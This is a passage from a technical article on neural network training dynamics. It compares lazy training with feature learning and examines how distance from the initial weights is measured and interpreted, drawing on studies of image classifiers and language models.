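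On CIFAR-10, however, the error of a wide residual network fell at a similar rate to its kernel's up to about 10,000 training images, where the network began to pull ahead. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the initial kernel suits the target. Kernel regression learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. For image classifiers, these are smooth patterns and, in convolutional networks, local ones. The labels of photographs depend a good deal on both. Products of many inputs have small eigenvalues, so kernel regression learns them later. Geiger and colleagues also trained on 10,000 images, so their tests may have favoured lazy training.

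### Features that change without helping

Although feature learning accounts for these large gains, Göring and colleagues argue that the amount of feature learning doesn't predict how well a network generalizes. They define the value of the learned features as the test error of the tangent kernel at initialization minus the test error of the network, and ask whether existing measures of feature learning track this difference.

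Experiments compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain nothing that could help on new data, so a measure of useful features should distinguish the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. On the staircase task, the kernel changed by clearly different amounts for true and shuffled labels once there were a few thousand examples. Multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference, but the test error stayed almost the same.

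A second measure counts how many of the last hidden layer's features are needed to account for 95% of the learned function, with a low count indicating strong feature learning. It also failed to distinguish true from shuffled labels, giving similar counts for both on both tasks. A third measure, based on how much of a layer's space each feature occupies, differed between true and shuffled labels in the first layer when there was plenty of data. However, it too depended on the output scale, and interpreting it requires knowing which inputs matter.

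Göring and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage on the staircase to better features, so these experiments don't show that feature learning is irrelevant to generalization. In their appendix, they also counted the features needed to express the true target, instead of the function the network had learned, and this count closely followed the test error. But computing it requires knowing the target. The experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and one staircase function, so they can't establish how often strong but useless feature learning occurs in practice.

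### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on large language models concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that pretraining is not lazy, based on learning rates, initial weights and depth scaling. This evidence is less direct than measurements of the tangent kernel.

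Haas and colleagues asked whether language models become lazy as they get wider. Under the standard parametrization, Adam changes hidden activations by a constant amount at any width n if the learning rate falls like 1/n. In their language-model experiments, the best learning rates fell more slowly, roughly like 1/√n. When they held the trainable scale factors in the normalization layers fixed, the decline came closer to 1/n, but in neither case was it fast enough to make the hidden layers lazy.

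This argument relies on the weight changes staying aligned with the activations they multiply, so that their effects add up. Haas and colleagues measured this alignment in transformers of different widths. It weakened somewhat during training, but even after about 2,000 batches it hardly depended on width.

Experiments on eight-layer fully connected image classifiers also compared the regimes by varying the loss function. Under the standard parametrization, wide networks can learn features only with cross-entropy, which gave clearly higher training accuracy than squared loss. Under μP, networks can learn features with either loss, and the choice of loss mattered much less. This is good evidence that the learning regime accounts for much of cross-entropy's advantage, at least in fitting the training data.

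Small initial weights also push a network away from lazy training. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, tested whether such weights improve pretraining. They drew each weight with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is usually ½. Setting γ = 1 makes the initial weights about 45 times smaller in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

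The smaller weights lowered the loss at every model size, but only by 0.003 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about 0.05 for one with 100 million. Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking benefit to two parts of the architecture:

- **Normalization.** These layers divide activations by their typical size, after adding a small constant ε to the squared size to avoid dividing by zero. With γ = 1 and a width of 2,048, the squared size is about 0.00000024, far below the usual ε of 0.00001, so the layer leaves the activations at about 15% of their intended size. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038. With γ = ½ it lowered it by only 0.001.
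- **Attention.** Language models tend to pay a disproportionate amount of attention to the first token, and small initial weights made this worse. Adding a gate that adjusts the output of each attention unit lowered the loss by about 0.047 with γ = 1, against 0.004 with γ = ½.

With both changes, the benefit of small weights persisted as the models grew. Hang and colleagues estimate that this benefit was equivalent to making the model 79% larger. They found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%. Some individual scores are hard to interpret because they were close to what guessing would give. For example, the score on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, rose from 25.3% to 27.1%. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics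 problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%.

With γ = 1, the rows of the weight matrices Hang and colleagues examined soon lined up along a few shared directions and later spread out again. The researchers tracked this with the stable rank, a rough count of the directions in which a matrix acts strongly, which dropped steeply and then climbed. With γ = ½, the stable rank started high and declined slowly. Even that slow decline suggests that standard training isn't fully lazy, because a matrix that stayed close to its random initial weights would keep nearly the same stable rank.

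Shrinking the initial weights further, by raising γ above 1, increased the loss again. With very small initial weights, the layers add almost nothing to the running representation at first, so the network starts out passing its input through almost unchanged. These models therefore did best with initial weights small enough to be well outside the lazy regime, but not vanishingly small.

Depth scaling is another way to test the effect of laziness. Dey and colleagues compared μP and their CompleteP rule with a rule that divides each layer's correction by √L, where L is the depth. In theory, the √L rule makes each layer lazy as the network gets deeper. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the word embeddings, it needed 19.6% more computation than μP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 23.7% more at 179 layers. On a set of language tasks, the 179-layer models averaged 50.1% with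 the √L rule, 52.0% with μP and 54.3% with CompleteP.

If lazy training makes poor use of depth, we would expect this ranking, but poorly tuned learning rates in the deeper μP and √L models could also explain it. Dey and colleagues measured laziness only in a toy model with one neuron per layer, where the √L rule brought the network closer to its linearization as depth increased. They present the link between laziness and performance as a heuristic. Simon and colleagues agree that the two rules lead to different solutions in transformers but say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

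Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task, looks much closer to lazy training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay nearly linear in their weights during this stage. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its pretrained weights, and proves an upper bound on how far the model can depart from its linearization at those weights. The tangent kernel stays nearly constant in this setting, and its properties help predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work. This kernel is computed at the pretrained weights instead of the random initial ones, so it already contains the features learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning can be lazy even after extensive feature learning.

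## How far trained weights lie from their starting point

Measuring how far a network's weights moved requires only two saved copies of the network, one from before training and one from after. The distance is harder to interpret because it depends on the size of the initial weights, the length of training and the optimizer's settings.

### Four measures and a yardstick

Researchers use four measures of the movement from the initial weights θ₀ to the weights θ_T after T steps:

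- The Euclidean distance is ‖θ_T − θ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights.
- The relative distance is the Euclidean distance divided by ‖θ₀‖, the length of the initial weight vector.
- The angle from the start is the angle between θ₀ and θ_T, as seen from the point where all weights are zero. Papers often give its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.
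- The path length is the sum of the lengths of all T steps.

*Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (Owen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.02 as the usual standard deviation for the initial weights of large language models. In a network with a million weights, the squared length of the initial weight vector is then about 1,000,000 × 0.0004 = 400, so its length is about 20. A second, independent initialization has about the same length and is almost exactly perpendicular to the first, because the products of corresponding weights have random signs and nearly cancel when added. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two are about √800, or 28, apart.

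| Change to the weights | Distance | Relative distance | Angle from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moves by about 0.002 in a random direction | 2 | 10% | 6° |
| All shrink to half their size | 10 | 50% | 0° |
| Each moves by about 0.02 in a random direction | 20 | 100% | 45° |
| A new random initialization replaces them | 28 | 141% | 90° |

The path the weights follow during training can be much longer than the straight-line distance between their initial and final values. If training takes 10,000 steps of length 0.02, all at right angles to one another, the weights travel a path of length 200 but end only 2 from where they started.

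The distance between two independent initializations, the yardstick used here, is smaller for networks with normalization layers, whose trainable scale factors all start at 1. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine of 0.374 between two such initializations of ResNet50, an image classifier, and attributes it to these factors. The two are therefore about 1.12 times their own length apart, instead of 1.41.

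### Distance as a measure of complexity

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the Euclidean distance between the initial and trained weights of fully connected networks with four hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They stopped each run at a chosen level of fit. In one experiment, they trained each network until the output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the examples.

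The distance between the initial and trained weights stayed roughly constant as the networks got wider, and sometimes fell. It grew with the number of training examples m, typically as m^0.25 to m^0.4, so ten times as much data multiplied the distance by about 1.8 to 2.5. It also grew with the share of random labels, especially in large training sets.

These results suggested that distance from the initial weights might explain why wide networks generalize. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the gap between a network's errors on training data and on new data. Many such bounds consider the set of networks that training might produce, and they are tighter if the networks in that set can't fit random labels well. A useful measure of complexity should therefore pick out a small set, and it shouldn't grow with width, because test error doesn't.

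The norm of the weights is a poor guide to generalization even before training. An untrained network doesn't depend on the training data, so its error on the training examples is an unbiased estimate of its error on new ones. But Nagarajan and Kolter show that the product of the layers' squared weight norms grows rapidly with width, which would wrongly suggest that wide untrained networks generalize badly. The distance from initialization is zero for every untrained network. After training, it hardly depends on width and is larger for networks trained to memorize random labels.

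For networks without nonlinearities, the ability of all those within a distance r of the starting weights to fit random labels is provably at most of order L·c^L·(r + 1)^L/√m, where L is the number of layers, m is the number of training examples and c is roughly constant. Width doesn't appear in the bound. Whether a similar bound holds for ReLU networks was left open.

Distance grows with the amount of training data, which is a problem for this approach. If the same bound held for the five-layer ReLU networks, where distance grows like m^0.25 with m training examples, the bound would grow like m^0.75. It would get looser with more data, while real networks generalize better. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) also shows that in some overparametrized examples, any bound that must hold for a whole set of networks at once is too loose to be useful. Distance tracks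 how much a network has memorized in these experiments, but nobody has turned it into a full explanation of generalization.

### Traces of the initial weights

In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) showed visually how the initial weights influence the trained ones. They set some of the initial weights between two hidden layers to zero, so that the remaining ones formed the letter "a" when displayed as an image. In a network with 512 neurons per hidden layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 training passes through a set of handwritten symbols. The letter didn't affect how well the network trained.

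They then varied the width from 10 to 1,000 neurons and tracked the root mean square change per weight. Wide networks reached a very low training loss and stayed near their initial weights. Very narrow ones trained badly and kept drifting away. On the symbols, networks with somewhat fewer than about 300 neurons trained well at first, but then their loss suddenly jumped and their weights moved far from the start. In a 256-neuron network, this movement erased the letter.

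Jesus and colleagues never saw a network reach a good minimum far from its initial weights, and they suggest that stochastic gradient descent can find good minima only near those weights. Their evidence is too weak to establish this, for three reasons.

The letter can remain visible even if the weights move far from their starting point. If training changed every weight at random by half the initial standard deviation, the relative distance would be at least 50%, but the weights inside the letter would still vary more than twice as much as those outside it.

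The change per weight also falls with width because wider layers have more weights. A layer connecting n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if the total distance stays constant as n grows, as Nagarajan and Kolter found, the root mean square change shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The relative distance also falls, but more slowly.

Finally, a network's gradients nearly vanish once it fits its data but stay large if it fails to fit. This alone would link good training to short distances, whether or not good minima exist farther away. The experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, and networks trained with other settings do perform well far from their initial weights. Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet20 to 91.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the cosine between its initial and final weights was about 0.3. Some of that similarity may come from normalization factors that started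 at 1.

### Curved paths in a few directions

In *Stuck in a What?* (2016), Lipton examined whole paths through weight space for a convolutional image classifier with 819,557 weights, trained on handwritten digits for 200 passes through the data. Five runs from the same initial weights, each with the examples in a different random order, ended about equally far from one another. The same thing happened when the runs also shared their first ten passes.

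The paths were strongly curved. Lipton analysed one with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The top two directions accounted for 81.4% of the variance along the path, and the top ten accounted for 95.6%.

A random walk gives almost the same figures, so they are not evidence that training used only about ten of the 819,557 available directions. In a long random walk through a space with very many dimensions, the k-th principal component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two therefore account for 76% and the first ten for 94%, even though every step goes in a new direction. The variance is concentrated in a few components because successive points on any path are close together, so slow, large-scale movements account for most of it.

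By the hundredth pass through the training set, all of Lipton's networks had stopped making errors on it, but their weights kept moving through a region of nearly constant loss. How far a network's weights end up from their starting point therefore depends partly on when training stops.

### Training length and learning rate

Hoffer and colleagues, in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), found that early in training, at high learning rates, the weights' distance from their starting point grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so it increases as much between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 100 and 1,000. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) states that in ordinary diffusion on a flat surface, distance grows like the square root of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would take the weights about 3.2 times as far. Hoffer and colleagues explain the slower growth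 by modelling training as a random walk over a rugged landscape, in which reaching a distance d takes about e^d steps.

The curve was logarithmic for every batch size tested, though the rate differed. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data. This helps explain an earlier finding, reported in *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), that networks trained with small batches ended 3 to 10 times farther from their starting weights than those trained with large batches.

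The learning rate has little effect on how far the weights move if the steps are small and free of noise, since shorter steps follow the same curve. It matters more when the gradients are noisy. AdamW rescales gradients so that each one eventually moves a weight by about the learning rate η, however small the gradient was. If the movements were purely random, t steps would change each weight by about η√t. With η = 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, the change would be about 0.095, almost five times the initial standard deviation of 0.02. With a tenth of that learning rate, it would be about half the initial standard deviation.

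### Weight decay and steady rotation

Most large networks are also trained with weight decay, which removes the initial weights directly. At each step, AdamW multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ before adding the new update, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. At a constant learning rate, the share of the initial weights that remains after t steps is about e^(−ηλt). With that λ and η = 0.0003, 37% remains after 33,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. If η instead falls linearly to zero over the 100,000 steps, 22% remains.

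*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the weights as a moving average of updates. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, updates much older than 1/(ηλ) steps hardly contribute to the current weights, and neither does the initialization once training has run much longer than that.

The weights don't shrink to zero, because the updates replace what the decay removes. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) calculate the weight size at which the two effects balance, assuming that the updates are mostly noise and therefore at right angles to the weights on average. In each step, decay reduces the average squared weight by a fraction of about 2ηλ, and the update adds about η² to it. These changes cancel when the average squared weight is η/(2λ), which in the example gives a typical weight of 0.039, about twice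 the initial size.

From then on, the length of the weight vector stays roughly constant while its direction keeps turning. Kosson and colleagues' formula gives a turn of about 0.1° per step with AdamW's usual momentum of 0.9. Over 100,000 steps, these turns would add up to about 28 full circles, but most of them cancel. The weights would end about 88° from their initial direction, at a relative distance of about 2.2, which is nearly as far as they would be from a new random initialization.

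This rotation comes from the geometry of the updates and doesn't require the loss to fall. The calculation treats training as a random walk, but Kosson and colleagues found that its predictions hold well in a variety of real networks.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on ResNet50, trained on the ImageNet photographs with stochastic gradient descent. They saved the weights after each of 90 passes through the data and averaged the cosines between all pairs of saved weights, including the initial ones. A lower average means the weights changed direction more.

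| Momentum | Weight decay | Average cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.764 | about 76% |
| Off | On | 0.901 | 72.6% |
| On | Off | 0.931 | 70.9% |
| Off | Off | 0.979 | 68.7% |

The networks that turned most were also the most accurate, the reverse of what Jesus and colleagues found. But the turning may not have caused the accuracy. Singh and colleagues kept all other settings fixed, including a learning rate that suits the standard combination. Switching off a momentum of 0.9 also makes the total effect of each gradient ten times smaller, much as a lower learning rate would.

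### Measurements on language models

*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) tracked a small language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. Some started from vectors based on images instead of random numbers. After 100 million words of training, the cosine between these embeddings and their initial values had fallen from 1.00 to about 0.15, an angle of about 81°.

The starting point still had an effect. The similarities between pairs of these words correlated at 0.31 with the similarities between their original image vectors, compared with 0.10 in a model without the special initialization. The angle between the initial and trained embeddings was almost as large as the angle between unrelated vectors, but the embeddings kept part of their arrangement relative to one another. A large movement therefore doesn't show that training erased the influence of the start.

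The distance also depends on how much the network has to change to lower its loss on the data. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) trained models first on sequences with various kinds of structure and then on language. Random numbers and protein sequences changed the weights much less than the data that helped most with language. The paper's explanation is that a random network is already close to a local optimum for predicting such sequences. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, random labels moved the weights farther because the networks had to memorize a fixed set of them.

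When a first stage of training helped with language, the weights moved less in the second stage. When the first stage used random numbers or proteins, the weights later moved as far as they would have with no first stage.

Other transformers learned less when their weights stayed close to their starting point. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) compared training from scratch on labelled data with self-pretraining, in which the model first learns from the same kind of data without labels. On two image tasks, the models trained from scratch generally stayed much closer to their initial weights. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, moved less than the other layers and had difficulty learning how those parts relate.

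The weights of larger language models seem to change direction less during training. Singh and colleagues analysed saved copies of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. In the four models they highlight, the average cosine similarity of the weights along the training path rose with size, from 0.650 to 0.815. They also prove that in the limit of infinite width, any training that keeps the activations stable leaves the direction of the weights unchanged. Because this holds even under the maximal update parametrization, where networks learn features, a small angle in a very wide network doesn't prove that training was lazy.

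Stronger weight decay should make language models lose their initial weights faster, and it can also improve the models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 20 tokens of text per weight. Loss on held-out text was lowest with a weight decay (λ) of 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the model, compared with the usual 0.1. At a fixed learning rate, these higher values shorten the time over which AdamW averages its updates to between a fifth and a tenth of the usual length. With 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but models pretrained with 0.3 did best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

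### Testing whether training happens in a tiny subspace

Other researchers have studied how many directions training needs. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) examined the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In classification, there are usually about as many of these directions as there are classes. Soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the subspace they span, and they change only slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may take place in this small subspace.

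Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer until the dominant directions contained more than 95% of the gradient's length. They then continued training in two versions. One kept only the part of each update in the dominant directions, which they recalculated at every step, and the other removed that part.

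When each update kept only its dominant part, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. Training worked as well as before when that part was removed instead, even though it made up most of each update. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. The result also held for momentum and Adam.

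Song and colleagues explain this with a loss shaped like a long valley with steep walls:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so a step moves the point 20 times as far across the valley as along it, although x is already close to its best value of zero. Noise from random batches keeps pushing the point slightly up the walls, and the gradient keeps pushing it back. These sideways movements add to the path length but mostly cancel, while the small movements along the floor reduce the loss. When Song and colleagues switched to the full gradient, which has no such noise, the dominant part almost disappeared, as the explanation predicts. With large learning rates it remained even without noise, because the weights bounced between the walls.

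*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) confirmed both results. It also found that removing the dominant part from the start often makes training unstable at larger learning rates.

Training does work when restricted to some other small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions according to how the final weights respond to small changes in the initial ones. Training worked in about 300 of the directions in which it shrinks such changes, and in about 1,000 of those in which it amplifies them. It needed about 4,000 of the remaining directions, in which changes pass through training almost unaltered.

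## What Euclidean distance between weights leaves out

Euclidean distance treats weight changes of the same size alike, regardless of how much they affect the network's output. A large change in the weights can therefore leave the network's function the same, while a change of about one percent can alter it a lot.

### Rescaled neurons

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. If you multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the neuron's output becomes ten times as large, and the smaller outgoing weight exactly cancels the increase. The function is the same, but the weights have moved from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), a distance of 9.04, which is more than six times the length of the original weight vector.

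*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's function unchanged, because max(0, αz) = α · max(0, z). Each hidden neuron has its own α, so the weights of a network with 1,000 hidden neurons generally lie on a 1,000-dimensional surface of weight settings that all compute the same function. The surface extends to infinity, so two of these settings can be arbitrarily far apart.

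*Path-conditioned training* (2026) points out that rescaled copies don't train alike. Suppose both versions of the neuron train on the input 1 with a desired output of 2. Under gradient flow, the squares of the two weights grow at the same rate, so the difference between the squares stays constant, and we can calculate the final weights exactly.

| Initial weights (incoming, outgoing) | Final weights | Distance | Relative distance | Growth of the tangent kernel |
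|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.414, 1.414) | 0.59 | 41% | 100% |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.001, 0.200) | 0.10 | 1% | 0.06% |

Both runs learn the same function, but the second is lazy because the hidden neuron barely changes and the change in the outgoing weight accounts for nearly all of the learning. How far a network moves therefore depends on how its initial weights are divided between layers as well as how much its function has to change.

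Gradient flow preserves the difference between the squares of the two weights, so it can't move them from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1). Weight decay can, because it steadily shrinks that difference. If training keeps the output about the same, the weights drift towards equal sizes. In this example they would move a distance of about 9 while the function hardly changed.

*Path-conditioned training* describes path-lifting, which removes this ambiguity by representing all rescaled copies of a network with the same list of numbers. For the one-neuron network, the list needs to contain only the product of the two weights.

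*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists similar redundancies in other parts of a network. Batch normalization divides a neuron's input by its spread across the batch, so doubling the weights that feed into the neuron moves them a relative distance of 100% without changing the output. In the attention layers of transformers, two weight matrices (the query and key matrices) affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by a matching inverse leaves the output unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) also describes weights that have no effect on the output for the given data. If a pixel is black in every image, for example, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the output on those images, but they would matter for a new image in which the pixel was lit.

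### Swapped neurons

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer can also move the weights a long way without changing the function. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1166 possible orderings. In a wide network with random weights, a random reordering replaces almost every weight with an independent one. The distance between the original and the reordered copy is then about 1.41 times the length of the weight vector, the same as the distance to a completely new initialization. Two networks that far apart may therefore compute exactly the same function.

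Researchers therefore often align two networks before measuring the distance between them. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) first rescale every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1. Then, starting from the first layer, they reorder the second network's neurons so that the directions of their weights match those of their counterparts in the first network as closely as possible. If the second network is just a shuffled copy of the first, this procedure almost surely finds the match. In general, it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest distance, and it ignores biases. After rescaling and reordering, Pittorino and colleagues consistently found that flat solutions, whose error rises little when the weights are perturbed, lie closer together than sharp ones.

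Other methods match neurons by what they respond to. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) run both networks on the training data and choose the neuron ordering that makes their activations correlate most strongly. They also work one layer at a time, because finding the best ordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable. The matches improved as the networks got wider.

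Reordering the neurons of independently trained networks to align them removes little of the Euclidean distance between their weights. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, searched for the orderings that minimize this distance. They also averaged the weights of two aligned networks and tested the resulting network.

| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Accuracy of the averaged network |
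|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 85.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 88.8% |
| Fully connected, clothing pictures | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | 88.3% |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | 98.4% |

Some of this reduction would probably occur even between untrained networks, since an algorithm searching so many orderings will find chance similarities. But the averaged networks work well, so the aligned networks must have something important in common.

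Ito and colleagues explain this by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple terms. Each term responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces output in one direction, with a strength called its singular value. The alignment mostly matched the strong terms of the two networks. The inputs to hidden layers also lie largely along the directions that the strong terms respond to, so these terms determine most of the output. The many weaker terms stayed unaligned and kept the networks far apart. Ito and colleagues also chose orderings directly to give the averaged network a low loss. The averages again worked well, but the distance between the VGG networks hardly changed, from 799.5 to 799.8.

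Aligning neurons matters mainly when comparing networks that started from different random weights. Within a single run, each neuron moves gradually from its own initial weights, so the neurons usually don't need reordering.

### Predictions that settle while the weights drift

Weights can also keep moving in real training without changing behaviour much. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared saved copies of the Pythia language models, using the probabilities they gave to 10,000 texts to estimate, in bits per byte of text, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

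Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of training, the squared distance between the weights and their values at step 120,000 grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps taken since then, as in a random walk. The divergence grew much more slowly, as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on model size. With a power of 0.2, ten times as many steps multiply the squared distance by 10 but the divergence by only 1.6.

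Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings give the same predictions, partly because neurons can be reordered. Reordering alone can't explain a gradual drift, because reordered copies of a network are usually far apart. A better explanation is that small weight changes in some directions barely affect the output.

Separately trained models also look much more alike when compared by the divergence than by their weights. Models with 410 million weights, trained from different random seeds, ended training about 0.1 bits per byte apart. For comparison, a single model typically changed by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte every 1,000 steps early in training, after the learning rate had warmed up.

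By contrast, rounding the weights of 50 popular language models to 8 bits each moved every weight only slightly but changed the models' predictions by a median of 0.44 bits per byte. This suggests that a small shift in the weights can alter predictions more than a new random start does, though the comparison is loose because the models were different.

### Euclidean and spectral size

A small change to the weights has a large effect when the changes to individual weights reinforce one another. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) makes this precise using two measures of a weight matrix, the table of weights that connects one layer to the next. The Frobenius norm is the matrix's Euclidean length, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

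An n-by-n matrix of independent random weights with a typical size of 1/√n has a Euclidean length of √n, because its n² entries have an average square of 1/n. At n = 10,000, that length is 100. The matrix's spectral norm is about 2 at any large width, and multiplying a typical vector by the matrix leaves the vector's length roughly unchanged.

We now add a rank-one matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. This adds u to the output, scaled by how much of the input lies along v. The added matrix's Euclidean length and spectral norm are both 1, which is 1% of the initial matrix's Euclidean length but half its spectral norm.

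The initial matrix turns the input v into a vector of length about 1, and the rank-one matrix adds another vector of length 1. If the two point in the same direction, the response to v doubles. A random change of the same Euclidean length does far less:

| Change to a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix | Relative Euclidean size | Relative spectral size | Size of the change in the response to v |
|---|---|---|---|
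| Rank-one matrix | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| Random matrix | 1% | 1% | 1% |

On a single training example, gradient descent makes a rank-one change to a layer's weights. The gradient for each weight is the error signal at the neuron that weight feeds, multiplied by the activation it receives. The step therefore has the form uᵢvⱼ, where v is perfectly aligned with the layer's input.

The gradient step for a batch of examples is a sum of several such matrices, but Yang and colleagues found that the sum still acts strongly in only a few directions. They calculated the stable rank of gradient steps in a layer connecting 300 neurons to 300 others. Stable rank is the squared Euclidean length divided by the squared spectral norm, and for this layer it could be as high as 300. It stayed below 10 even with large batches of CIFAR-10 images.

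An update changes a wide layer's features only if its spectral norm is comparable to that of the weights. The maximal update parametrization produces updates of this size. In an n-by-n layer, a rank-one update of this size has a Euclidean length about 1/√n times that of the weights. This ratio falls from 10% at a width of 100 to 1% at a width of 10,000, although the features change just as much.

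More generally, the relative length is about one over the square root of the weight matrix's smaller dimension. The earlier mean-field network had a single input, so its weight matrix had only one column and its weights had to move by 100% at any width. With 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the first layer's weights would have to move by about 2%.

Over a whole run, steps in different directions accumulate. A total change that acts equally strongly in r directions is √r times as long as a rank-one change with the same spectral norm. At a width of 10,000, such a change in 100 directions would have a relative distance of about 10%. The relative distance still approaches zero as the width grows, unless the number of directions grows in proportion to the width.

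Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 4,096 neurons, trained to near-zero loss on 200 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Under the maximal update parametrization, the relative change in the second layer's features and the relative spectral change in its weights both stayed roughly constant as the width n grew, while the relative Euclidean change in the weights shrank. Under the scaling of Jacot and colleagues, the feature change and the spectral change both shrank like 1/√n.

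In theory, a hidden layer's relative Euclidean change falls with width n like 1/n in the lazy case and like 1/√n in the feature-learning case. At a width of 10,000, these factors are 0.01% and 1%, so in either case the weights could appear to have barely moved. To tell the two cases apart, you would have to compare several widths or measure the spectral norm of the change.

The spectral norm of a weight change also has limitations. It measures the largest effect the change could have on any input of unit length, so a change can have a large spectral norm but no effect on the data if it acts only on directions that are absent from the layer's inputs. Rescaling neurons can also alter the spectral norm without changing the function the network computes.

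### Distance between outputs

Comparing what two networks compute avoids the problems of rescaled and reordered neurons. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, define the distance between two networks f and g as the typical difference between their outputs:

distance(f, g) = √E[‖f(x) − g(x)‖²]

Here E is the average over inputs like those in the data. You can estimate it by running both networks on a sample and comparing their outputs. A few hundred examples were enough to get within a few percent of the true value.

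Benjamin and colleagues tracked the output distance and the weight distance while a convolutional network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the outputs a lot. The ratio of output distance to weight distance then fell and levelled off about when the test error stopped improving, although both the weights and the outputs kept changing. Part of the fall may be due to measuring outputs as probabilities, which can hardly change further once close to 0 or 1.

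For most of training, the outputs changed less in epochs when the weights moved farther. Distance from the initial weights was a better guide because it rose with the change in the outputs, but the ratio between the two varied during training, so no fixed factor converts weight distance into a change in the function. The ratio also varied in networks trained without batch normalization and weight decay.

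In another experiment, three networks with different random initial weights trained on 5,000 images. Their weights started far apart and moved farther apart, but their outputs started almost the same, followed nearly the same path at first and diverged only late in training.

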